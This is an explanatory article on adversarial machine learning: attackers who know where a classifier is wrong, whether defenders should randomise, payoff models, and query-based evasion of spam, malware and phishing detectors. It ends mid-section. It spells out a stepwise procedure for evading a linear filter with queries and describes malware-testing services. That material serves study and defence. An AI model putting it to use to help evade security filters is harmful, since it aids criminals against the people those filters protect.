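# Attackers who know when a classifier is wrong, and whether the defender should randomise

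## What it means to know when a classifier is wrong

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. An antivirus scanner labels files as malicious or harmless, a spam filter does the same for email, and a face-recognition gate matches a photograph to a name. Classifiers make mistakes, and some people exploit them. Adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks, mostly measures how often an attacker can make a classifier fail. A narrower problem is that of attackers who can tell, for each input, whether the classifier is right or wrong, and who spend effort only where it benefits them. Some researchers have concluded that a defender facing such an attacker should choose some answers at random. Others disagree, and much of the disagreement is about what the attacker knows and what resources an attack requires.

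Criminals have paid for this kind of knowledge. Until May 2025 malware developers could take a file to AVCheck, a website where they could test whether various antivirus programs would detect it. The Netherlands Police, in *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, called it one of the largest services of its kind when they shut it down together with the American and Finnish authorities. Developers used such sites alongside "crypting" services, which disguise malware so that scanners have trouble recognising it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, the combination lets criminals make their malware undetectable. (In January 2026 the Dutch authorities announced the arrest of a man they suspect of running AVCheck, as Red Hot Cyber reported in *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026).)

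A customer who has written a new piece of ransomware knows that the file is malicious, and the test shows him whether each scanner flags it. If a scanner passes the file, the scanner is wrong, and he can release the file unchanged. If the scanner flags it, the scanner is right, and he has to disguise the file and test again. He has paid to learn the correctness bit, which is whether the classifier's current answer for one input is right or wrong.

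### Natural error and adversarial risk

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its true label and $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives it. The natural error $e$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong when nobody interferes:

$$e = \Pr[f(x) \neq y]$$

The probability runs over the inputs that the classifier meets in ordinary service.

An attacker replaces the input $x$ with a different input $x'$. Researchers choose how different the two may be, usually by fixing a perturbation limit $\varepsilon$, the greatest allowed distance $d(x,x')$. This limit stands in for the requirement that an altered photograph still look the same to a person. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 as a typical limit for CIFAR, a family of benchmark collections of tiny photographs. Under that limit, no colour value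 may change by more than about 3% of its range.

Adversarial risk is the expected share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong when an attacker may alter each of them within the limit:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\right]$$

The formula gives each input a score of 1 if the classifier mislabels any $x'$ within reach of it and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over all inputs. Pydi and Jog, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, warn that the field has no single agreed definition. They start from the formula above and prove that several rival versions give the same number under stated conditions.

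Because the label $y$ stays fixed while the input moves, even the best possible classifier can have an adversarial risk above zero. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture lie less than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Some point between them is then within $\varepsilon$ of both, and whichever label the classifier gives that point, one of the two pictures counts as an error.

### The two facts behind the correctness bit

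To know whether $f(x)=y$, an attacker ordinarily needs to know both the classifier's answer, $f(x)$, and the true label, $y$, which come from different sources. The AVCheck customer knows both. A spammer who never learns where his messages landed knows the true label (spam) but not the filter's answer. Someone with a copy of an image classifier and a folder of unlabelled medical scans can see every answer but can't tell which are wrong. A person who forwards unfamiliar material through a remote filter that gives no feedback knows neither the answer nor the label.

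The usual way of grading attackers covers their access to $f(x)$ but not whether they know the true label of a new input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a "whitebox" attacker, who has full knowledge of the model's internals and training data, from a "blackbox" attacker, who can at most ask the model to label inputs. Leaving out knowledge of the true label often does no harm in security work, because people who make malware or fake photographs know what they made. It matters more where the true label is hard to establish.

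Adversarial risk assumes that the attacker has both facts, because the search for a damaging $x'$ uses $f$ and $y$ together. A *discriminating* attacker has both facts, or at least knows the probability that the classifier is right on the input at hand, before deciding whether and how to attack it. An *unconditional* attacker knows only how often the classifier is right on average. He may know that a scanner misses 2% of malicious files, but not whether his own file is among them.

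### Two uses for the same bit

An attacker can use the correctness bit to find inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, without altering any of them. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes the simplest version, the "test set attack", which he credits to Gilmer and colleagues. The attacker submits ordinary examples until the classifier makes a mistake, then submits that same example every time after that. If the classifier's natural error rate is $e$, the search takes $1/e$ tries on average, or 50 tries for an error rate of 2%. If an attacker with 10,000 submissions finds a mistake on the 50th, the remaining 9,950 will also be errors, which brings the error rate to 99.51%. Goodfellow calculates that the classifier would need a natural error rate of roughly one in ten thousand to hold that attacker to 5%.

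The other use is to leave existing errors alone and alter only the inputs that the classifier gets right. Pinot and colleagues observe that in the standard model the attacker "has no downside to attacking", even when the input is already misclassified or when no permitted change could work. They show that if every attack carries a penalty, however small, the best attack changes only inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that lie close enough to its decision boundary, the line where its answer flips, to be pushed across. This attacker therefore needs to know more than whether the classifier is wrong, because attacking a correctly classified input that is too far from the boundary would incur the penalty and fail.

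How an attacker can use knowledge of a classifier's errors depends on whether he can choose his starting point. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. He has to use that match, so if the detector doesn't already miss it, he must crop or re-film the picture until it does. A malware author has far more freedom, and Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that one would limit himself to small changes to a randomly chosen malicious file. Yet they found well over fifty papers on defences that assume a random starting point and a small change. Goodfellow similarly criticises the usual measure of robustness because it takes the worst case over alterations but only an average over starting points, so it doesn't account for an attacker who looks for a favourable starting point.

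An attacker can also combine the two uses. In Goodfellow's example, specially patterned glasses can fool a gate. An organisation that can test the system offline may look for a recruit whose face, with the right glasses, reliably gets through. The error rate measured under attack is then roughly the share of the population worth recruiting.

"Discriminating" is a descriptive label for these attackers, not an established term. The closest term in Pinot and colleagues is "regularized adversary", an attacker whose score they reduce by a penalty, for instance on the share of inputs he alters. Their name refers to the penalty, which makes the attacker selective. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) use "indiscriminate" for an attacker who has no particular target and would be content with "any false negative". They contrast it with "targeted", meaning aimed at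 one input or a few. A malware author who tests a hundred variants and releases whichever one the scanners miss is therefore both indiscriminate in their sense and discriminating in the sense above. The meaning of "targeted" has also changed. Both Goodfellow and Gilmer and colleagues use it for an attacker who wants one specific wrong label.

### How robust error splits

Each use of the bit draws on a different part of the classifier's total error under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the total, which they call robust error and which is the adversarial risk defined above, as a sum:

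$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

$R_{\text{nat}}$ is the natural error $e$. $R_{\text{bdy}}$, the boundary error, is the probability that an input is classified correctly before any attack but lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) describes these inputs as correctly classified points that a powerful adversary might still flip. The two terms add up to the error under attack because each input that counts as an error under attack was either already misclassified (the attacker can choose to change nothing) or correctly classified but within reach of a wrong answer, and no input is both.

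Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and 300 of the other 950 are close enough to the boundary for an attacker to flip the prediction. Natural error is then 5%, boundary error is 30%, and robust error is their sum, 35%.

A defender can reduce one term while increasing the other. Zhang and colleagues build a small example in which inputs lie along a line and the true label alternates in strips of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the strips perfectly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, and no attacker can make it worse, so its robust error is only 50%. But an attacker who looks for existing mistakes will find them on half of all inputs. A similar trade-off occurs outside toy examples. Goodfellow notes that adversarial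 training, which teaches a classifier on attacked examples, often raises natural error somewhat, and the test set attack exploits natural error.

To measure how good an attack is, rather than how bad the classifier is, experimenters usually compute the attack success rate only on inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. In the illustration that gives 300 out of 950, or about 32%. Otherwise, an "attack" that changed nothing would score 5%. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that also take in video and text, explains that the rate should measure failures the attack caused, without inflation from the model's baseline errors. *SAIPAS* (2025), on fooling radar target recognition, calls the same ratio the "fooling rate".

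The restricted rate does not measure how safe a classifier is. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) sets it beside adversarial accuracy, the share of all inputs still correct after the attack, and the two are linked by

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = (1-e)\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

Two classifiers can both have an attack success rate of 10% while their natural errors are 1% and 30%, which makes their robust errors 10.9% and 37%. The experimenter also has the correctness bit, because they have the labels and run the classifier on clean inputs first. The success rate is not evidence about whether an attacker in the field would have it.

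### Matching pennies

Whether a defender should randomise is a question for game theory, and the children's game of matching pennies contains most of the ideas needed to answer it. Two players each lay down a coin, and the first wins a penny from the second if the faces match and loses one to the second if they differ. The game is *zero-sum*, since whatever one side gains the other loses. Pinot and colleagues also treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the defender picks a classifier to minimise the error under attack and the attacker picks alterations to maximise it.

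A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy. The first player's best response to heads is heads, and the second player's is tails. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by being the only one to change strategy. It is *pure* if neither player randomises. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because in each of the four outcomes the loser would have won by turning the coin over.

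The game does have a *mixed* equilibrium, one in which at least one player randomises. Let the first player show heads with probability $p$. If the second player answers with tails, he wins with probability $p$ and loses with probability $1-p$, so his average gain is $2p-1$. If he answers with heads, it is $1-2p$. At $p=0.6$, he can play tails every time and gain an average of a fifth of a penny per round. His average gain is zero for both answers only when $p=\tfrac12$. The same reasoning applies with the players exchanged, so in equilibrium both players toss their coins.

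The first player can announce the probability without losing anything, but has to hide how the coin lands each time. If the second player can see the result before choosing, he wins every round, even if the coin is fair.

The counterpart in classification is a *mixture*, a defence that picks one of several classifiers at random, with known probabilities, for each input. Suppose two classifiers are both right on some input, but one permitted alteration fools only the first and another fools only the second. If the defender always uses the same classifier, an attacker who knows which one it is always succeeds. If the defender tosses a coin between them, an attacker who knows the probabilities but not the *draw*, the classifier picked for that input, succeeds half the time. The comparison fails if a single alteration fools both classifiers, because the attacker then succeeds whichever one is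 picked.

Real classifiers face many inputs at once, and theorists have reached opposite results about whether the full game, like matching pennies, lacks a pure equilibrium. Pydi and Jog prove that one exists when the perturbation limit is the attacker's only restraint, while Pinot and colleagues prove that none exists when the attacker is also penalised for altering inputs.

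## How knowing the errors changes the attacker's payoff

The cost of attacking matters even when the attacker never alters an input and only decides which inputs to submit, which is a much simpler setting than the full game. A spammer with a thousand drafts is in this position if he can only choose which of them, if any, to send.

### A model with one decision

Let an error be worth 1 to the attacker, and let each attempt reduce his payoff by $\lambda$ whether or not it succeeds. The loss might be a domain name he can't reuse, a stolen account that the provider suspends, or an hour of work. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the defence gets input $x$ wrong. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer to the same input, so its $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1. If the defence randomises, $p(x)$ can lie anywhere in between. The average of $p(x)$ over all inputs is the natural error $e$.

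Submitting $x$ earns the attacker $p(x)-\lambda$ on average. The unconditional attacker doesn't know $p(x)$, so every input looks to him like the average one. He submits everything if $e$ exceeds $\lambda$ and otherwise nothing, which earns him

$$U = \max(0,\; e-\lambda)$$

per opportunity, where an opportunity is an input that he could submit, whether or not he does. The discriminating attacker decides input by input and earns

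$$D = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max(0,\; p(x)-\lambda)\right]$$

Take $e=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.3$ (illustrative figures, not measurements of a real system). A blind attempt has an average payoff of $0.1-0.3=-0.2$, so the unconditional attacker doesn't attack. Against a deterministic classifier, the discriminating attacker attacks only the one input in ten that will succeed and gains 0.7 on it, or 0.07 per opportunity. If the defence instead errs with probability 0.1 on every input, no input is a better target than any other. Every attempt then loses 0.2 on average, so the discriminating attacker doesn't attack either. Both defences would score 90% on an ordinary accuracy test.

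The figure of 0.07 assumes that the attacker has to take inputs as they come. If he can search at no cost for a weak input and then use only that one, he gains 0.7 per attack against the deterministic classifier. Lowering its error rate doesn't help, even to one mistake in a million inputs, provided that he can still find the mistake. Searching usually has a cost, though. If each try costs 0.3 and the error rate is 10%, he needs ten tries on average to find a weak input, which cost 3 and bring in 1. Submitting the same input three more times recovers the loss, and he profits from every submission after that. The evenly spread defence has no such input to find.

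### Why the knowledge never lowers the payoff

The graph of $\max(0, p-\lambda)$ against $p$ is flat at zero until $p$ reaches $\lambda$, then rises in a straight line. The function is therefore convex, meaning that a line drawn between any two points on the graph never passes below it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average input. Here the average of the values is $D$ and the value at the average input is $U$, so $D$ is never less than $U$.

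The same result makes intuitive sense, because an attacker who decides case by case could still make the same decision every time, so he can't do worse than one who must make a single decision for all cases. He does strictly better only if the knowledge changes some of his decisions, which requires some inputs to have $p(x)$ above $\lambda$ and others below it.

For a deterministic classifier with a 10% error rate, the value of the bit depends on the cost as follows:

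| Cost of an attempt, $\lambda$ | Payoff without the bit | Payoff with the bit | Value of the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The bit is worth nothing to the attacker when attempts are free, because submitting an input that is sure to fail then loses nothing. It is worth most when $\lambda=e$, where an attacker without it breaks even.

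Free attempts make knowing the classifier's errors worthless only if the attempts are also unlimited. Suppose a mail provider charges nothing but lets a spammer send only ten of his thousand drafts, of which the filter would miss a hundred. If he picks at random, one gets through on average, but if he knows which drafts the filter misses, he can get all ten through. A quota therefore works like a price per attempt, because each blocked message uses up one of the ten he is allowed.

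### Spreading the errors

For a given error rate $e$, the discriminating attacker's payoff is lowest when the defence errs equally often on every input. He then gets $\max(0, e-\lambda)$, the same as if he knew nothing. His payoff is highest against a deterministic classifier, where he gets $e(1-\lambda)$. No defence can give him more, because $\max(0,p-\lambda)$ never exceeds $p(1-\lambda)$ when $p$ lies between 0 and 1.

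The defender can bring the attacker's payoff to zero without spreading the errors evenly, as long as no input has a $p(x)$ above $\lambda$. With $e=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.3$, all the errors could fall on a third of the inputs if the defence gets each of those wrong no more than 30% of the time. When $\lambda$ is below $e$, spreading the errors reduces the payoff but can't bring it to zero. At $\lambda=0.05$, it cuts the payoff from 0.095 to 0.05.

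Randomising stops helping if the attacker can see the result of the random draw, as in matching pennies. It also helps less if the attacker can easily retry the same input.

### Why random flipping doesn't work

The obvious way to make a classifier unpredictable is to flip some of its answers at random. Suppose there are two labels, and the defender flips each answer with probability $r$. The defence now errs with probability $r$ on inputs that the classifier had right and $1-r$ on inputs that it had wrong. Starting from a 10% error rate, the new rate is

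$$0.9\,r + 0.1\,(1-r) = 0.1 + 0.8\,r$$

Flipping one answer in ten raises the error rate from 10% to 18%, but lowers the attacker's payoff (again at $\lambda=0.3$) only from 0.07 to 0.06. The lowest payoff from flipping is 0.04, at $r=0.3$, where the defence is wrong on 34% of inputs. If the defender flips any more often, the inputs that the classifier originally got right become worth attacking as well. At $r=0.5$ every answer is a coin toss, so errors are equally likely on all inputs.

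Random flipping does so much harm because the classifier is right nine times as often as it is wrong. For every flip that corrects a mistake, an average of nine flips make a correct answer wrong.

### Classifiers with different mistakes

To spread errors without adding any, the defender needs several classifiers that are about equally accurate but wrong on different inputs. Suppose two classifiers each err on 10% of inputs and never on the same one. If the defender picks between them with a coin toss, the error rate is still 10%, but a fifth of the inputs now each have a 50% chance of error. The attacker's payoff falls from 0.07 to 0.04. With three such classifiers it is 0.01, and with four it is zero, because no input then has more than a 25% chance of error.

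Randomising reduces the attacker's payoff less when the classifiers make the same mistakes. If two classifiers share half of their mistakes, the payoff is 0.055, and if they share all of them, it stays at 0.07. Four classifiers that err independently would reduce it to about 0.011, but one input in 10,000 would fool all four. An attacker who can search freely would still get a payoff of 0.7 per attack after finding such an input.

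Real classifiers may share many weaknesses. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of model to recognise phishing sites, the fake pages that criminals use to steal passwords. Each model judged a site by the same 30 features, such as its links, its security certificate and the age of its domain. The researchers gave each change to a feature a difficulty score, from 1 for a change that a phisher could make within a day to 4 or more for changes that take weeks. For each page that a model detected, they then found the changes with the lowest total score that would get it past that model. The median total was 2 for all four models, and between 82% and 96% of these changes were to just three features. They didn't test whether the same edited page fools all four models, but a defender who picked at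 random among models like these, which all use the same features, would probably gain little.

If at most one of the four classifiers in the example is wrong on any input, a deterministic majority vote is right on every input. So the example shows how a mixture spreads errors, but it gives the defender no reason to prefer a mixture to a vote. The theorems on mixtures concern the harder case in which the attacker may also alter inputs.

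### Attacks that use existing mistakes

In the test set attack, the attacker only selects inputs. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that this simple attack is a serious test of any proposed defence, and that the defences they surveyed fail it. Many of those defences were more vulnerable to the attack than an undefended model, because they had raised the natural error.

Their real-life example was "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judged whether a photograph contained a hot dog. People on Twitter posted pictures it had misclassified, including ones of a granola bar and a traffic cone. They presumably did this without any special expertise in machine learning.

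Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, altered correctly labelled photographs to make two versions of an image classifier mislabel them. Without access to the model's internals, the attack needed about 63 queries on average against the ordinary version and 72 against an adversarially trained one. The two versions mislabelled 6.9% and 17.4% of unaltered photographs respectively, so an attacker who just submitted ordinary photographs would find a mistake after about 14 tries on the first and 6 on the second. Adversarial training barely slowed the attacker who alters images, and it made existing mistakes more than twice as fast to find. An attacker who can see inside the model needed only 7 queries to alter an image successfully against the ordinary version and 21 against the trained one. For him, altering images was faster than looking for existing mistakes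 in the ordinary version, but slower in the trained one.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, dissented in the same paper, arguing that the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, common to many models and repeatable. In the payoff model, these properties determine how much effort the search takes and how often the attacker can reuse what he finds. A classifier with more errors could therefore be safer if its errors are harder to find or stop working after one use. Goodfellow also thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present or never present. A chart in the paper shows that one robust image classifier was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

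*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) makes a similar calculation for companies. It assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, that a robust model is wrong no more often on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, before counting the cost of training it. Both calculations treat the share of attacks as fixed, although an attacker who weighs costs will attack more often when it pays better. They also assume that the attacker alters inputs. If he instead submits inputs he already knows the model gets wrong, he gets past either model, and the robust one has no advantage to make up for its extra errors.

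### What real attackers do

Evidence from the field mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues' claim that attackers prefer simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case of criminals using the mathematical attacks that researchers study. Those attacks follow a model's gradients, the directions in which a small change to the input most affects the output. A security company then gave them data on some 9,000 pages that its working phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that were decades old, among which Eykholt and colleagues list blurring, cropping and misspelling. The data leave out any page that the detector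 confidently passed as harmless. The researchers' own verdict on whether real attackers ever compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Phishing detectors also make many mistakes that criminals can exploit. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. Six of the detectors missed an average of 38.62% of 312,355 real phishing pages imitating brands the detectors had learned, with individual rates from 19% to 69%. Some of the missed pages had no logo, and one spelled "facebook" in capitals. Phishers seem to feel little pressure to improve. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) studied 1,300 ready-made kits for building phishing sites and found that their methods of evasion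 had not changed in any critical way over the years.

But an attacker who uses simple methods doesn't necessarily know when the classifier is wrong. Someone who removes a logo from a page may have tested it against a detector, or he may have guessed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites an argument that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors are blind changes, made without knowing or querying the model. An attacker who works like this is close to the unconditional one, and spreading errors evenly would not reduce his payoff. The pages that Ji and colleagues collected are ones that got past the detectors, but we can't tell from them what their makers knew beforehand.

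The other unknown is $\lambda$. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour, which the researchers think matters a great deal. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries because it relied on its own expertise, but it was the last to submit. Counting queries alone would understate the effort behind that attack.

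### Making a poor model look good

Someone who knows where a classifier is wrong can also use that knowledge to hide its mistakes. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) define a hypocritical example as an input that the classifier originally got wrong but gets right after a small alteration. The usual attack does the reverse, altering an input the classifier gets right so that it gets it wrong. Hypocritical examples are dangerous when a buyer or regulator tests a model before approving it, because a bad model may pass on tampered test images and then fail in use. Tao and colleagues imagine a saboteur dressed as a road cleaner who subtly alters the stop signs along the official test route for self-driving cars.

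In their experiments, an image classifier with 94.4% accuracy on clean test images scored 100% on altered ones. So did a classifier trained on data with 90% noisy labels, which was right on only 9.8% of clean images, about the same as guessing among ten categories. The alterations stayed within the usual perturbation limit for such photographs. A saboteur with the correctness bit would need to change only about 56 in every thousand test images for the first classifier.

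Adversarial risk doesn't measure this danger, because it counts every misclassified input as an error, whether or not someone could alter it so that the classifier gets it right. Adversarial training helps somewhat. With one standard method, accuracy rose from 84.1% on clean images to 96.9% on altered ones, so the saboteur could still hide about four-fifths of the mistakes. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) shows that the same kind of alteration, applied to the training data instead of the test images, can completely undo the protection that adversarial training gives.

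## How attackers learn the bit, and how models represent partial knowledge

The payoff model has only two kinds of attacker. One knows $p(x)$, the probability that the defence gets input $x$ wrong, for every $x$. The other knows only the average of $p(x)$. Most real attackers know more than the second but less than the first. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, criticised earlier work for assuming that a spammer knows the filter perfectly, which they thought was rarely true. They wrote that attackers in practice have to rely on some mix of prior knowledge, observation and experiment.

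### Five levels of access

Researchers' assumptions about what an attacker can see range from everything to nothing. If he knows the true label, his access tells him the following about a single input:

| What the attacker can see | What he can work out about one input |
|---|---|
| The classifiers, their probabilities and the draw | The correctness bit |
| The classifiers and their probabilities, but not the draw | $p(x)$, which settles the bit only where the classifiers are all right or all wrong |
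| Answers to his own queries | The bit for any input he has submitted, if the classifier is deterministic |
| Nothing directly, but he has a prior belief about which classifier the defender uses | The average of $p(x)$ over the classifiers he thinks possible |
| Nothing | At most the average error rate, $e$ |

The top two rows differ only if the defender randomises. In the earlier example of a coin toss between two classifiers that never make the same mistake, an attacker who knows only that the coin is fair earns 0.04 per opportunity. If he can see how the coin lands, he earns 0.07, as much as he would against either classifier alone. With no access to the classifiers, he doesn't attack.

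A fixed secret can look like a random choice to an attacker who has only a prior belief. Suppose the defender picks one of the same two classifiers once and keeps it, and the attacker thinks either is equally likely. If he attacks an input that only one of them gets wrong, he has a 50% chance of success, the same as against the coin toss. But he learns from the result which classifier the defender has, and then knows the bit for every input. If the defender tosses the coin afresh each time, the result of one attack doesn't help the attacker predict the next draw.

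Queries also reveal less about a mixture. Each answer comes from a randomly drawn classifier, so the attacker has to repeat a query to find out whether the classifiers disagree. If they do, five repetitions will reveal the disagreement 15 times out of 16. He then knows that $p(x)$ is neither 0 nor 1, but he still can't predict the next answer.

### Buying answers

AVCheck's customers paid for answers to queries. When the authorities shut the site down on 27 May 2025, they seized four domains and a server. The official announcement, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, doesn't list the domains, but The Hacker News (2025) names AVCheck's as one of them, and CyberScoop (2025) identifies two others as related crypting services. According to the announcement, investigators made undercover purchases from the services and confirmed that they were designed for crime. It also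 cites court documents that use email addresses and other data to link the services to known ransomware groups. Douglas Williams, who runs the FBI's Houston office, said criminals use services like these to "refine their weapons against the world's toughest security systems".

A site that tests a file against many products can also help an attacker who doesn't know which product a victim uses. If only some scanners miss the file, he has the bit for each scanner but still has to guess which one he will face, unless he keeps altering the file until every scanner misses it. This knowledge may not last, because a vendor can update its scanner after the test.

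### Evading a filter with queries

Lowd and Meek worked out how many queries an attacker needs. In their model, the attacker can submit any input and see whether the classifier labels it malicious. This is often called a membership query. A spammer knows that his message is spam, so he can work out the correctness bit from the label.

He doesn't need to reconstruct the whole classifier. He has an ideal message $x^a$, the one that would sell the most, and wants the message closest to it that the filter lets through. Lowd and Meek measure the loss from changing the message as

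$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, such as whether a certain word is present, and $a_i$ is the cost of changing it by one unit. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. If all messages were worth the same to him, he wouldn't need any queries, because he could just send the one that gets through.

Linear classifiers are easy to evade. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. When the features can take any numerical value, the attack works as follows:

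1. The attacker starts from the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the message that gets through. At some point the label flips, so the feature he has just changed must matter. This takes at most as many queries as there are features.
2. He adjusts that feature until the message is almost exactly on the decision boundary.
3. From there he varies each of the other features until the label flips. The size of the change he needs reveals that feature's weight relative to the others.
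4. He returns to his ideal message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

The attacker can get as close to the optimal evasion as he likes, and the number of queries he needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Words are harder, because a word is either present or absent and the spammer can't make a single change as large as he needs. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given word ever affects the filter's answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. But the spammer can do well without this information. He starts from a message that gets through and moves it back towards his ideal message, undoing any unnecessary change and replacing two changes with one wherever the message still gets through. If he minds every change equally, he ends up with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

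This kind of search is hard against some classifiers. Suppose a filter lets through only two messages, and the attacker has the one that is worth less to him. He can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying an exponential number of possibilities. Such a filter would be useless for email, but it shows that the number of queries an attacker needs depends on the shape of the classifier as well as on how often it is wrong.

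To test the method, Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The simulated spammer sent messages to a test account and saw which ones the filter blocked. Using a dictionary of 23,000 words, he typically needed 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other, and in the worst case almost 6.5 million. With a list of only 1,000 random words, the typical figures fell to 23,000 and 9,000. His disguised messages never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes. These figures leave out the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which he couldn't start because he never found a word that changed the filter's answer.

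Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries. They expected a spammer with some knowledge of the field to need far fewer, as the winners of the 2021 phishing contest did. The model counts queries but attaches no penalty to them, whereas a real mail provider might close an account that sends thousands of blocked messages. Lowd and Meek left open how well the method would work against a filter that gives noisy answers or one that the defender often retrains.

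### When the attacker doesn't know the truth

So far the attacker has known the true label. Statisticians have studied what happens when he doesn't in hypothesis testing, where a defender must decide which of several sources produced some data. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, give the example of identifying which camera took a photograph by the "fingerprint" the camera leaves in it. An attacker may want to remove one camera's fingerprint or implant another's, so he may alter the data whichever source produced them.

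A "hypothesis-aware" attacker knows which of the two sources produced the data and can use a different method for each. A "hypothesis-unaware" attacker sees the data but not the source, so he has to use the same method for both. The aware attacker could also choose to use one method for both, so the defender does at least as well against the unaware attacker.

Jin and Lai, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hypothesis Testing*, give an example that shows how much it can help. Source A and source B are equally likely, and each produces a number from 1 to 6. The attacker sees the number and may change it by at most 1, and the defender then guesses the source from what is left. The table gives the probability of each number, in thirty-seconds, when both sides play as well as they can:

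| Number that the defender sees | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A, no attack | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Source B, no attack | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Source A, unaware attacker | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Source B, unaware attacker | 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Either source, aware attacker | 8 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

Without an attack, the defender guesses A for 1, 2 and 3 and B for the rest, and is wrong 11 times in 32, or about 34% of the time. The aware attacker makes the two sources look identical, so the defender is wrong half the time. The unaware attacker can't do that. His best attack turns both 2 and 4 into 3, and both 3 and 5 into 4. A 2 is more likely to come from A and a 4 from B, so merging them produces a number that is equally likely to come from either. The defender can still learn something from 1 and 6, so the error rate rises only to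 14 in 32, or about 44%. The aware attacker adds five errors in 32 and the unaware one adds three, so not knowing the truth reduces the damage by two-fifths.

Ignorance of the truth matters even more if each attack reduces the attacker's payoff. Jin and Lai don't include such a reduction, but its effect can be calculated from their numbers. Suppose the attacker can't change the numbers and only decides which ones to submit, and each submission subtracts 0.4 from his payoff. The aware attacker submits only those that the defender will get wrong and averages $\tfrac{11}{32}\times 0.6$, or about 0.21 per opportunity. The unaware attacker can calculate that the defender has a one in three chance of being wrong on a 1, 3, 4 or 6, and a 4 in 11 chance on a 2 or 5. Both are below 0.4, so he submits nothing. The defender's rule is deterministic, but its errors look almost evenly spread to someone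 who doesn't know the truth, so the defender gets the benefit of spreading them without having to randomise.

The aware attacker's advantage disappears if both attackers can change the data enough. In another of Jin and Lai's examples, with 110 possible values, only the aware attacker can reduce the defender to guessing when the limit on moving a value is 20 places, but both attackers can when the limit is 24.

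Pan, Li and Tan (2022), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*, study a defender who can keep collecting data until she is confident enough to decide. For two sources, they show that she needs no more data to reach the same accuracy against an unaware attacker than against an aware one, and sometimes needs less. They couldn't find the equilibrium of the unaware game, so exactly how much the attacker's ignorance helps her in this setting remains unknown.

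### Knowing the truth but not the data

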